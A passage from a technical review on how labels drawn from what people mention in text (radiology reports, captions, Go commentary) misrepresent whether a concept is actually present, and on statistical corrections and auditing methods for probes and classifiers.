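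1. They trained an image network on the CheXpert X-rays, using the labels that the program had extracted from the reports.
2. The network scored all the MIMIC-CXR images for the 14 categories.
3. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict those scores from the reports.
4. They fitted a logistic regression that converts BERT's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each condition. This step used the image labels of the 500 CheXpert studies, leaving out each study in turn for testing.

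VisualCheXbert's average F1 against the image labels was 0.68, up 0.14 from the extraction program's 0.54. It also agreed with the image labels better than the radiologist who read the reports did. But nearly half of the gain comes from one condition, enlarged mediastinum, where F1 rose by 0.53. Answering "yes" for every study would score 0.67 on that condition, compared with VisualCheXbert's 0.73. The average gain over the other seven categories is about 0.08. F1 hardly changed for edema and effusion, where reporters often relied on earlier scans.

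The first step could reintroduce the reporting bias. The image network learned from mention labels, so it should give low scores to the kinds of enlarged heart that radiologists leave out of their reports, and BERT then learns to reproduce those scores. The final step uses presence labels and can correct some of this bias. The intermediate versions of the model in the paper help separate the two effects.

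| Method | Average F1 | F1 for enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction program alone | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Extraction program, then logistic regression on image labels | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Image network and BERT, with a cut-off for each condition | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Image network and BERT, then logistic regression on image labels (VisualCheXbert) | 0.68 | 0.62 |

A few hundred presence labels, with no image network at all, account for 0.11 of the 0.14. The image network and BERT add the remaining 0.03. (The third method also needed presence labels, from 200 other studies, to choose its cut-offs.)

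The image network was a fairly good teacher, with an AUC of 0.875 on the image labels across all conditions. But the paper doesn't test whether the network did worse on hearts that radiologists tend not to mention, such as those of patients in intensive care. If it did, the logistic regression could correct part of the error, because its inputs include BERT's score for support devices.

VisualCheXbert still takes only the report's text as input. If a report never mentions the heart, the model must infer its size from other findings, such as edema, which often occurs with an enlarged heart. These guesses are right often enough to raise the F1. But a probe trained on them would partly learn to detect edema, so better agreement with the image labels doesn't guarantee better labels for probing.

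### Labels that contradict their own report

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found a different source of error. Two radiologists looked at 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels, and said whether they agreed with the label. They agreed with only 49–59% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. The researchers then read the reports for the images where at least one radiologist had disagreed.

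In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 disputed cases, the label in 5 and neither in 1. For MIMIC-CXR, the counts are 61, 8 and 5. These add up to 74, but the paper gives the total as 71, and its counts of each radiologist's disagreements imply 65 or 66. Even if the true total is 66 and all 8 extra cases belong to the first group, the report would still have supported the radiologist in 53 of 66 cases, or 80%.

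In most of the disputed cases, the reporter had described the image correctly and the extraction program had misread the description. One report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the image as showing pneumonia. Program errors did not cause every dispute. The study renamed the label "Lung Lesion" as "Lung Cancer", and a radiologist could accept the original label but reject the new one. Agreement on that label was only 15–40%.

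These results are compatible with the high omission rates in the other studies, because the sample could reveal few omissions. Five of the six groups contained images already labelled positive for a disease, and the radiologists judged that label. Only the 20 images labelled "No Finding" in each collection could show that a report had omitted every finding. The radiologists rejected 15–25% of those labels, most often because they saw an enlarged heart or an effusion.

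Both errors can affect the same labels. In the 1,000 studies that Olatunji and colleagues examined, the extraction program found 240 enlarged hearts in the reports, while radiologists reading the same reports found 37. The program added about 200 false positives, and the reports themselves had omitted more than 100 enlarged hearts.

Extraction errors are easier to fix than omissions from the reports. For *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions (2026)*, a physician checked the findings extracted from 500 randomly drawn sentences in CT reports. Of 709 extracted findings, 92.2% were correct, and the extraction captured 97.9% of the findings stated in the sentences. Another 2.8% were recommendations, medical history or comparisons with earlier scans rather than image findings. As extraction improves, omissions from the reports will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

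### Sparse autoencoders scored on report labels

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. To find out what the autoencoder's features represent, they took 200 CheXpert images for each of 14 classes and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with each label. The paper doesn't name the source of the labels. But only 700 CheXpert studies have labels based on the images themselves, and several conditions are rare among them, so most of the labels must have come from reports.

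The entropy of a feature's correlations with the labels is 0 if the feature correlates with a single label and 3.8 if it correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 for the autoencoder's features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own activations. These averages correspond to spreading the correlation evenly over 4.8 and 5.2 labels, so the improvement is small.

Report labels limit how well even a perfect feature can do on such a test. In the 1,000 studies labelled twice, a feature that was active for exactly the 121 hearts the image readers marked would have a correlation of only 0.14 with the report label. A perfect feature for devices would reach about 0.6. These figures would change in a set with equal numbers per class, but the difference between the conditions comes from the reporters. A feature that responds only to the hearts reporters mention would correlate better than the perfect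 one. A low entropy therefore shows that a feature follows one reported condition more than the others, but not that it detects every case of that condition.

The feature names came from a separate step that used no CheXpert labels. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, looked at 30 images that activated a feature and described what they had in common. It then used the description to pick out matching images from a new set of activating and non-activating ones. Twenty-one differently named features and two of MedCLIP's own activations scored above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. But the autoencoder has 8,192 features and MedCLIP has 512 activations, so the success rates are similar (about 0.3% and 0.4%) if the researchers tested them all. The paper's comparison of the full score distributions is better evidence for the autoencoder because it doesn't depend on these totals.

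MedGemma uses the images, which is an advantage over labels from reports. It may still miss the same findings as the reporters, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that it detected few small effusions and mildly enlarged hearts. The best-scoring names include "severe cardiomegaly" (a severely enlarged heart) and "large left pleural effusion", and none describes a mild case. The choice of images could also explain the lack of mild cases, since half of the images were the ones that activated the feature most strongly. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check the names.

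Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) relied more on text in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes the Findings section of a report from an X-ray and, if available, an earlier image and report. GPT-4o named the model's features, then tested each name by using it to predict which new examples would activate the feature. It received only the text that accompanied the images, because the researchers doubted it could interpret X-rays. Of the 16,384 features, 288 had an F1 score above 0.75.

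Two of these features are called "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" and "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis". The test can't show whether they differ in the way their names suggest, because GPT-4o was never shown whether the lung in the image had collapsed. A third feature, which tracks the word "however" in clinical findings, scored 0.93. Such high scores are weak evidence about what the model detects in an X-ray.

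Other medical studies don't use reports. *Mammo-SAE (2025)* uses about 20,000 breast X-rays annotated for masses and suspicious calcifications. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning (2026)* examines CT and MRI scans without accompanying text. Its concept labels come partly from segmentation, which outlines structures in the image, and partly from a vision-language model. It compares the scores with a null baseline. The segmentation labels don't depend on what someone chose to write, but the vision-language model's labels may.

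For chest X-rays, researchers could use the 500 CheXpert studies with image labels from five radiologists. For each category with enough positives, they could test whether each MedSAE feature correlates better or worse with the image labels than with the report labels. If a feature for enlarged hearts correlates much better with the image labels, it is probably detecting enlarged hearts that the reports don't mention.

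## Statistical corrections when only the text is available

Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a patient may have diabetes even if their medical record lists no diagnosis of it. Similarly, a concept may be present in an input even if the accompanying text doesn't mention it. Positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning, trains classifiers on such data. It treats inputs whose text mentions the concept as positive and all others as unknown. The aim is then to estimate how many of the unknown inputs are positive without anyone checking them.

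### Rescaling under a constant mention rate

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that presence is easy to recover under two conditions. No text may name a concept that is absent, and every case of the concept must have the same chance c of a mention, whatever the rest of the input looks like. They call the second condition "selected completely at random". With no false mentions and a mention rate of c, the earlier identity for the probability of a mention reduces to P(mentioned | x) = c × P(present | x). Dividing by c gives the probability of presence:

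P(present | x) = P(mentioned | x) / c

If reviewers mention a quarter of all ataris, a well-trained probe outputs 0.25 when an atari is certainly present, and dividing by 0.25 turns this into 1. Lowering the probe's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.125 gives the same classifications. Rescaling keeps the inputs in the same order, so it can't change a probe's AUC.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the probe's output over held-out inputs that have a mention. If each of these inputs certainly contains the concept, the correct output for each is c. In a simulation, they labelled 20% of 500 positives at random, and the method estimated c as 0.193 from only 20 held-out examples. But if the activations leave some doubt about presence, the average falls below c and the rescaled probabilities are too high. Using the highest output instead requires certainty about only one input, but a single unusual example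 can then distort the estimate.

Bekker and Davis used 11 datasets where the labelled examples were a random subset of the positives to compare methods for estimating how common a concept is. Estimates from Elkan and Noto's method were off by an average of 27 percentage points, and those from the best method by 8, even though the mention rate was constant.

An uneven mention rate causes a different error. In the earlier example of contested positions, reviewers mention 80% of the 1,000 contested ataris and one in 15 of the 3,000 quiet ones. A perfect predictor of mentions outputs 0.8 and 0.067 for the two groups, and its average output over the mentioned positions is 0.65. Rescaling then gives a contested atari a 1.22 probability of being present, which is impossible, and a quiet one a probability of 0.10. The method would estimate about 1,530 ataris instead of 4,000. The 0.10 is more dangerous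 because it looks like an ordinary probability.

### Correcting the AUC

Rescaling repairs a probe's outputs but not its score, because the test labels still count omissions as negatives. Jain and colleagues, whose 2017 paper contains the shrinkage formula for the AUC, solved it for the true value. If there are no false mentions,

true AUC = (observed AUC − a/2) / (1 − a)

where a is the share of unmentioned inputs that have the concept. In the running example of 10,000 positions, 3,000 of the 9,000 unmentioned positions contain an atari, so a is one third. The table applies the formula to three detectors. The last one fires on every fight, including the 1,500 fights that contain no atari.

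| Detector | AUC on mention labels | Corrected AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every atari | 0.833 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Fires only on contested ataris | 0.889 | 1.08 | 0.625 |
| Fires on every fight | 0.806 | 0.96 | 0.500 |

The correction returns the presence detector to its true score. It gives the contested-only detector an AUC of 1.08, which is impossible because AUC cannot exceed 1. The error comes from assuming a constant mention rate. The fight detector is the worst case because its corrected AUC of 0.96 looks excellent, even though it carries no information about atari. A corrected AUC within the possible range therefore doesn't show that the assumption holds.

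An impossible value can also come from a wrong estimate of a. Suppose a researcher estimates that 48% of the positions contain an atari when the true figure is 40%. The best method above made errors of this size on average. The estimate of a then becomes 0.42, and even the perfect presence detector gets a corrected AUC of 1.08. In a small test set, chance alone can push a good detector's corrected AUC slightly above 1.

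The formula can be used to test whether the mention rate in real data is constant. If it is, no detector can score above 1 − a/2 on mention labels, and false mentions at a constant rate only lower this ceiling. In the Go study, the detector for the keyword "wall" scored 0.74 on the reinforcement-learning network. That is too high for a constant mention rate if more than 52% of the boards whose comments don't contain the word have a wall by the researchers' rule. Tomlin and colleagues have the labels needed to check this, though the score could also be too high because reviewers use the word more narrowly than the rule does.

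If some mentions are false, the correction also needs b, the share of mentioned inputs that really have the concept:

true AUC = (observed AUC − (1 − (b − a))/2) / (b − a)

If 100 of the 1,000 mentions of atari are false, the perfect detector's observed AUC falls to 0.78. The full formula still corrects it to 1, while the simpler one, which ignores false mentions, gives 0.92.

Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 datasets by hiding the labels of most examples and adding known amounts of false positives. They chose the labelled positives at random, so the constant-rate assumption held by design. Such tests can confirm that the corrections work when people omit things at random, but they don't measure the error when omissions aren't random.

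### When the mention rate depends on the input

More recent methods replace the constant c with a mention rate e(x), called the propensity score, that can vary by input. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that each kind of positive's share of the mentioned cases is e(x)/c times its share of all positives, where c is now the average rate. Contested ataris have a rate of 0.8 against an average of 0.25, a factor of 3.2, so they make up 25% of all ataris but 80% of the mentioned ones.

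Reweighting can correct for unmentioned cases if the mention rates are known. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) reason that a mentioned case with mention rate e stands for 1/e cases, of which 1/e − 1 went unmentioned. They therefore count it as 1/e positives and subtract 1/e − 1 from the negatives.

| | Contested ataris | Quiet ataris |
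|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 800 | 200 |
| True mention rate | 0.8 | 0.067 |
| Cases that each mention stands for | 1.25 | 15 |
| Estimated number of ataris | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Estimate if the rate were 0.25 for both | 3,200 | 800 |

With the true rates, the weights recover both groups exactly. A constant rate of 0.25 gives the right total of 4,000 but reverses the proportions, so a probe trained with it would still learn mostly from fights. The method also relies heavily on its rarest examples. If a researcher sets the rate for quiet ataris at one in 30 instead of one in 15, the estimate for that group doubles. The method cannot recover a kind of case that people never mention, because the text contains no examples of it to weight.

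The rates are usually unknown, and estimating them from the same data requires a further assumption. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) lists three that researchers have used. The table adds a fourth, from the two papers by Bekker and Davis's group, and shows how human commentary can violate each one.

| Assumption about the mention rate | How human commentary can break it |
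|---|---|
| It rises with the probability that the concept is present | People leave out what is obvious |
| It follows a formula with a few unknown numbers | Nobody knows which formula describes a reviewer's attention |
| Researchers know it for every mentioned input | Somebody has to measure it, which takes presence labels |
| It depends only on a few known attributes of the input | Writers may respond to anything in the input |

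The last assumption is the most promising for probing. If a researcher can sort Go positions into fights and quiet positions, and the mention rate is constant within each group, they can apply the constant-rate method to each group separately. In the example, the highest output is 0.8 among the fights and 0.067 among the quiet positions, and dividing each group's outputs by its highest output gives the correct answer in both. Each group also needs some positions in which an atari is certain, or the highest output would understate the mention rate.

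With many attributes, the groups become too small, so Bekker and Davis fit two models together, one for presence and one for the mention rate. The procedure estimates how likely an attribute is to be present in each input whose text doesn't mention it, retrains both models on these estimates and repeats until they converge. The models may be able to separate presence from mention only if they use different inputs. This condition is easier to meet for diseases that doctors test for according to a protocol than for images, where the same pixels often help predict both presence and mention.

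Two other methods relax the requirements but still need assumptions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) allow any bias in the positives, provided that the distribution of the negatives stays fixed. Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, make a more general assumption about how positives get their labels, so they don't have to estimate the rates.

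### Why the text alone can't settle the question

Every method needs an assumption, because the data reveal only the product of two unknowns, the probability that a concept is present and the rate at which people mention it when it is. For example, Misra and colleagues' image classifier couldn't determine from captions whether a fence was present but rarely mentioned or probably absent. Bekker and Davis describe the extreme case for their own method. If the mention rate is 1 for every input, meaning that people never omit anything, a classifier that simply predicts mentions fits the data perfectly.

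Their remedy is to multiply the estimated mention rates by a number below 1 in each round of training, which pushes the method towards solutions with more omissions and more hidden positives. According to Bekker and colleagues, methods that assume a constant mention rate share this bias, since they all attribute as many missing labels as they can to omission rather than absence. This is sensible for atari, because the board position determines whether there is one, so any uncertainty in a mention predictor's output must come from the reviewer or the probe. It is riskier for "thickness", because strong players may disagree about whether a group is thick, and the method would treat their disagreement as omission.

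Researchers can test the constant-rate assumption. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states that, under this assumption, the labelled positives have the same mix of features as all positives. The assumption fails in the Go example, where 80% of the mentioned ataris are contested but only 25% of all ataris are. But measuring the second figure requires a set of ataris chosen without regard to whether anyone mentioned them.

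### Several texts about one input

Ecologists have a similar problem when a volunteer hears no toads at a pond, because toads may still live there. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) solves it with repeated visits. If a volunteer hears toads on the second and fourth of five visits, toads live at the pond and the three silent visits are misses. Ecologists can use ponds like this one to estimate the detection rate, and use that rate to estimate how many of the ponds with five silent visits have toads.

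For texts, let ψ be the share of inputs that have the concept and r the mention rate. If two people write about each input independently, then

P(the first text mentions it) = ψ × r

P(both texts mention it) = ψ × r × r

Dividing the second probability by the first gives r, and dividing the first by r gives ψ. This calculation requires the second text because a single set of labels doesn't contain enough information to determine both r and ψ.

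MacKenzie and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to volunteers' records from 29 wetland sites in Maryland. Volunteers had heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but the estimated share of sites where toads lived was 49%, with a standard error of about 13 points. For the spring peeper, a frog that is easier to detect, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where volunteers had heard it.

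In simulations, the method worked well with five visits and a detection rate of at least 30%, or with two visits and a rate of at least 50%. At low detection rates, some occupancy estimates approached 100%, because the model could hardly distinguish an empty site from one where observers had missed the animal on every visit. MacKenzie's group advises caution when detection rates are below 15% and there are fewer than seven visits. Many concepts in captions, such as jewellery, have mention rates that low.

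Pooling texts also directly identifies more of the positives. If each caption has a 25% chance of mentioning a concept that is present, at least one of five independent captions will mention it in 76% of the images that have it (1 − 0.75⁵). If the chance is one in 15, the figure is only 29%.

Both calculations fail when writers share habits. The table compares what two reviewers per position would reveal if they mentioned ataris at random with what they would reveal if both favoured contested ones.

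| | Every atari has a 25% rate | Contested 80%, quiet 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where one given reviewer mentions atari | 10% | 10% |
| Positions where both do | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Estimated mention rate | 25% | 65% |
| Estimated share of positions with an atari | 40% | 15% |

The true share is 40% in both columns. The two reviewers in the right-hand column never talk to each other, but they care about the same fights, so a mention by one raises the chance of a mention by the other from 25% to 65%. This agreement makes the formula overestimate how thorough they are. Pooling five such reviewers would also find only 47% of the ataris, compared with 76% for five independent reviewers.

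With more texts per input, a researcher can detect the problem from the pattern of mentions. Five reviewers with these habits would leave about 765 positions with exactly one mention, mostly quiet ataris, whereas a constant mention rate of 65% would leave about 70. The researcher could then fit a model with two rates. MacKenzie and colleagues propose mixture models of this kind for ponds that differ in unknown ways. But more texts don't help with cases that nobody ever mentions. If captioners never mention the plaster on a wall, even five hundred captions won't show whether the wall is plastered.

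Texts written for different purposes should share fewer omissions than five captions written under one set of instructions. Five captions sampled from the same language model are probably the worst choice, because the model is likely to omit the same things each time.

False mentions are a further problem because MacKenzie's model assumes that nobody hears a toad where there is none. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller and colleagues, 2011) extends such models to false detections, which had received less attention than misses. False detections matter more when researchers pool texts. If each of five reviewers independently names a nonexistent atari in one out of 60 positions without an atari, at least one of them will do so in 8% of those positions.

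### Leaving unmentioned concepts out of the loss

Researchers can leave unmentioned inputs out of a concept's training loss instead of estimating how many are positive. The usual loss for a model that predicts many concepts sums one term for each concept-image pair. This method, called masking, deletes the terms whose labels are unknown, so the model isn't penalized for predicting a concept that nobody checked.

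*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling missing concept labels on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A language model listed concepts for each class, and an object detector called OWLv2 searched each photograph only for the concepts of its own class. The detector therefore never looked for most of the 4,751 concepts in any given photograph, so the missing labels come from the search procedure rather than from human omissions. The researchers trained one model with zeros for these concepts and another with masking, which leaves them out of the loss.

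The choice of labels barely affected accuracy, which was 81.91% with zeros and 81.44% with masking, but it changed the models a great deal internally. The masked model gave high activations to an average of 106 more unsearched concepts per image than the model trained with zeros. When the researchers removed all the unsearched concepts, 30.63% of the masked model's predictions changed, although its accuracy fell only to 80.86%. The same removal raised the other model's accuracy to 86.46%. Part of that rise may come from a leak, because the list of searched concepts depends on the correct class.

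The extra activations could be correct detections or false alarms. Shi and colleagues had people check 453 image-concept pairs from 151 images. The checkers judged the concept to be present in 90.7% of the sampled pairs that the detector had marked positive, and in 72.9% of the sampled pairs where the concept had a high activation but the detector hadn't searched for it. This is good evidence that labeling the unsearched concepts as zero would often be wrong, and the paper recommends masking when annotations are incomplete.

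The sample contains only concepts that the model strongly predicted, so the 72.9% is not a base rate. If it applied to the whole vocabulary, a typical photograph would contain more than 3,000 of the 4,751 concepts. It also doesn't measure the share of present concepts that the model finds, because the audit didn't sample unsearched concepts with low activations.

Masking is harder to use with mention labels. In Shi and colleagues' data, the detector searched for some concepts and didn't find them, which provides negative examples. A keyword search provides only positives and unknowns. If a researcher masks all the unknowns, a probe can reach a perfect loss by predicting "present" every time. The negatives must come from another source, such as explicit denials in radiology reports, or unmentioned concepts so striking that any writer would have mentioned them if they were present. Denials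 are a biased sample too, because people deny what somebody might have expected. A probe trained on "no pleural effusion" against "pleural effusion" learns from patients for whom someone had reason to consider an effusion.

### Why random label flips don't imitate omission

Two studies from 2025 tested how wrong concept labels affect concept bottleneck models, which predict an image's class from its predicted concepts. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each binary concept label with a fixed probability. On the bird dataset CUB, flipping 40% of the labels reduced species accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%, while concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, apparently because small errors in many concepts add up. Even when the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its correct value at test time, the model trained on 40% noise reached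 only 53.1% species accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels.

Accuracy fell unevenly across the concepts. For one species of sparrow, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, including the five that mattered most for recognising the bird. A training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%.

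These results are alarming, but they don't predict what omissions would do. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images.

| | Flip 40% of all labels | Omit 75% of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a positive label | 41% | 1.25% |
| Positive labels that are correct | 7% | 100% |
| Unlabelled or negative images that have the concept | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Measured AUC of a perfect detector | 0.52 | 0.98 |

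Random flips give a rare concept more false positives than true ones, while omissions make it rarer but leave the remaining positives correct. In Park and colleagues' data, flipping evened out the concepts' frequencies until, at 40% noise, most occurred about 2,000 times. Omission in human text does nearly the opposite, since it leaves "person" common and makes "necklace" even rarer. Flips are also equally likely in every image, so they can't train a model to label atari only when it occurs in a fight.

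Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, acknowledge that real errors are often structured. They flipped labels according to how confident CUB's annotators had been, from 10% for the most confident to 40% for the least. In this test, their new loss function raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and concept AUC from 0.876 to 0.913. These flips are closer to the errors of a tired or doubtful annotator, but they are still a poor match for the omissions of a Go reviewer, who is most likely to leave out an atari when everybody can see it. The flips also went in both directions again.

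Their loss compares the label with a concept value sampled from the model and updates the model only when the two differ. By the paper's formula for the average update, and for a single concept, a probe trained this way on ataris with a 25% mention rate would settle at 0.37, compared with 0.25 under the usual loss. For quiet ataris, the output would rise from 0.07 to 0.21. Both outputs stay below 0.5, and the inputs keep the same ranking. The loss would reduce the effect of omissions on the outputs but wouldn't remove the preference for contested positions.

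### What a small audited sample adds

A researcher who checks even a few hundred inputs can test competing explanations instead of assuming one. Suppose they examine 100 of the mentioned Go positions and 300 of the 9,000 unmentioned ones, both drawn at random, and record whether each has an atari and, if so, whether the atari is contested. On average, the first sample would contain 80 contested and 20 quiet ataris, and the second about 7 contested and 93 quiet ones. Scaled up to the full set, these counts give mention rates of about 79% for contested ataris and 7% for quiet ones. The contested rate is rough because it depends on only about seven unmentioned cases, but sampling error could not plausibly make the two rates equal.

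The same sample provides an estimate of a for the AUC correction. With 300 positions, the 95% interval for a is about 0.28 to 0.39. Over that range, the perfect detector's corrected AUC lies between 0.96 and 1.05, which is consistent with its true score of 1. The contested-only detector's corrected AUC lies between 1.04 and 1.14. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, error in a no longer explains this result, and the assumption of a constant rate must be dropped.

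Audited labels also improve the weights. The mention rate is the probability of a mention divided by the probability of presence. A researcher can estimate presence on the audited sample, use it to estimate how the mention rate varies, and apply the result to the thousands of unaudited positions. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest saving effort in a similar way in field surveys, by visiting some ponds repeatedly and the rest only once. In radiology, image labels for only 500 studies accounted for most of VisualCheXbert's improvement over the extraction program.

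Random samples are less useful for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 1% of the inputs whose text doesn't mention it, 300 random checks will find about three cases, too few to compare mention rates between groups. Checking more of the inputs that a probe scores highly would find more cases, but each case must then be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample must also include some low-scoring inputs, or the audit would miss the positives that the probe has learned to score low, as the audit of unsearched ImageNet concepts could have done.

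## Labelling and testing presence directly

To audit mention labels, a researcher needs to know whether the concept is present in each input. The researcher can compute this from the input, ask people about every concept in every input, or ask them about every concept in a random sample of inputs.

### What each kind of label costs

Computed labels take the least effort to produce. Once somebody has written a program that counts liberties, labelling another million Go positions takes almost no extra work, and the same is true of engine-computed chess labels. But the program repeats any mistake in its rule on every input, so it is worth checking some of its answers by hand first.

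For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues had workers label 328,000 photographs for 91 kinds of object, and judged that asking 91 yes-or-no questions per photograph would cost too much. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), people took an average of 1.6 seconds to accept or reject a box that a program had drawn around an object. At that speed, eight workers per photograph would have needed over 100,000 hours to answer all 91 questions, and searching a whole photograph is probably slower than checking a box. Lin and colleagues instead asked which of 11 broad groups, such as animals, each photograph contained. Workers then looked for particular kinds of object only in the groups they had marked. This took about 20,000 hours, or 27 seconds per worker per photograph.

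Even people looking for objects miss some. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) repeated the procedure on 300 COCO photographs with new annotators, who found 84.7% of the object kinds in COCO's own annotations. Lin and colleagues reduced such misses by counting an object as present if any of the eight workers marked it. As with pooled texts, this also lets in more false marks, so the project needed later stages where workers could report that the object wasn't there.

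Labelling a random sample takes much less time. One annotator could answer all 91 questions about 300 photographs in about 12 hours, at 1.6 seconds per question. This would give a mention rate for every common concept, though not for rare ones.

*LVIS* (2019), a collection with a large vocabulary of object categories, checks each category in only some of its images. Each category has one set of images in which annotators have outlined every instance and another in which they have confirmed that there are none. The second set supplies the true negatives that mention labels lack. Annotators can also skip ambiguous images, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Because the sets aren't random samples, they can't be used to estimate a mention rate without weighting.

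Another way to save effort is to verify only a list of candidate labels. In *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators confirmed or rejected each candidate by majority vote. Each candidate went either to seven people on a crowdsourcing platform or to trained staff, with three staff members for difficult classes such as "ginger beer" and one for easy classes. If the candidates come from captions, this procedure removes labels for things that are mentioned but not present, but it can't find things the captions omit.

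### How the question affects the answer

Asking people about a single concept can bias them toward answering "yes". ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class and asked workers which of the resulting images contained it. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked workers the same kind of question about several plausible labels for each of 10,000 images. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's label. Some of these other labels were correct, since more than a fifth of the images contained several objects. But workers often accepted many labels even when they saw only one object in an image.

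Workers accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose among them side by side. Choosing works for "Scotch terrier" and "toy terrier", because a dog can't be both, but "atari" and "eye" can both be present on the same board, so each needs its own question. A researcher can measure the effect of suggestion by including inputs known to lack the concept and counting how often people answer "yes".

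Letting people tick every concept that applies causes the opposite error. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite survey research showing that people tend to tick the first plausible option and give the rest less thought, so a concept left unticked, like one left unmentioned, may still be present. Pavlovic and colleagues instead had 480 people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six people per image. For ordinary handwritten digits, the majority answer differed from the original label in about 3% of images. For artificial images that blended two digits, it differed from a digit-recognition model's label in about 33%. Model labels are therefore a risky substitute for human labels in ambiguous cases.

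Without an "unsure" option, raters must give a firm yes or no to borderline cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what this could hide in ratings of toxic comments. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and the rest answer "no or unsure". If one in six of the rest would also have accepted "toxic", half of all raters accept that label, which puts it right at the threshold for a majority. The study assumes these shares rather than measuring them, but a small change in how people resolve their doubts can reverse a label.

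Asking annotators for a probability instead also causes problems. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), many annotators of bird photographs consistently assigned too much probability across groups of attributes. They also gave substantial probability to attributes that researchers usually filter out of the dataset. A simpler solution is to keep "unsure" as a third answer and report a probe's score with and without the inputs marked "unsure".

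### Tests that separate presence from mention

With presence labels, a researcher can discard every input whose text mentions the concept and test the probe on the rest. The concept is present in the remaining positives and absent from the negatives. Predicting what a writer will say then doesn't raise the probe's score.

The researcher can also take only inputs that contain the concept and check whether the probe scores the salient cases above the dull ones. A probe that responds only to presence should have an AUC of about 0.5 on this comparison. The table shows the results of both tests for the detectors from the running example of 10,000 Go positions.

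| Detector | AUC on mention labels | AUC on unmentioned positions | AUC for contested over quiet ataris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every atari | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fires only on contested ataris | 0.89 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Ranks contested ataris first, then quiet ones, then all other positions | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fires on every fight | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The contested-only detector beats the every-atari detector on mention labels but is close to chance on unmentioned positions. The fight detector falls below chance because only 7% of the unmentioned ataris are in fights, compared with 25% of the positions without an atari. The detector that ranks all the ataris correctly passes the first test, as it should, and the second test shows that it also responds to salience.

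A probe may have an AUC above 0.5 in the last column only because it gives higher scores to large groups or clear photographs, not because it has learned what people find worth mentioning. Comparing cases matched for size and stage of the game would reduce this problem.

A more direct test removes the concept from the input and keeps everything else the same. A presence probe's output should then change, while the output of a probe that relies on the surroundings should stay nearly the same.

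### Go positions that differ by one stone

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 such pairs. In each original position, a candidate move creates an atari by leaving an enemy group with one liberty. They relocated one earlier stone so that the same move no longer creates one.

They tested LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. They had fine-tuned it to produce a Go term, a win rate and a comment for each candidate move.

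| Label in the original position (atari) | Label in the altered position (no atari) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Not atari | 14.6% |
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |
| Not atari | Atari | 1.5% |

Only the first row is correct. The model responded somewhat to the stone's location, since its label changed in the right direction about ten times as often as in the wrong one. But in 84% of the pairs, the label didn't change.

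An easier test would have hidden this failure, because the model is much better at telling ataris from unrelated moves than from moves that nearly create one. Chen and colleagues also asked about a second move that wasn't an atari in either position, and the model labelled it correctly both times in 91.8% of pairs. The model's balanced accuracy is 83% with the second move in the original positions as the negative examples, but 57% with the altered positions as negatives.

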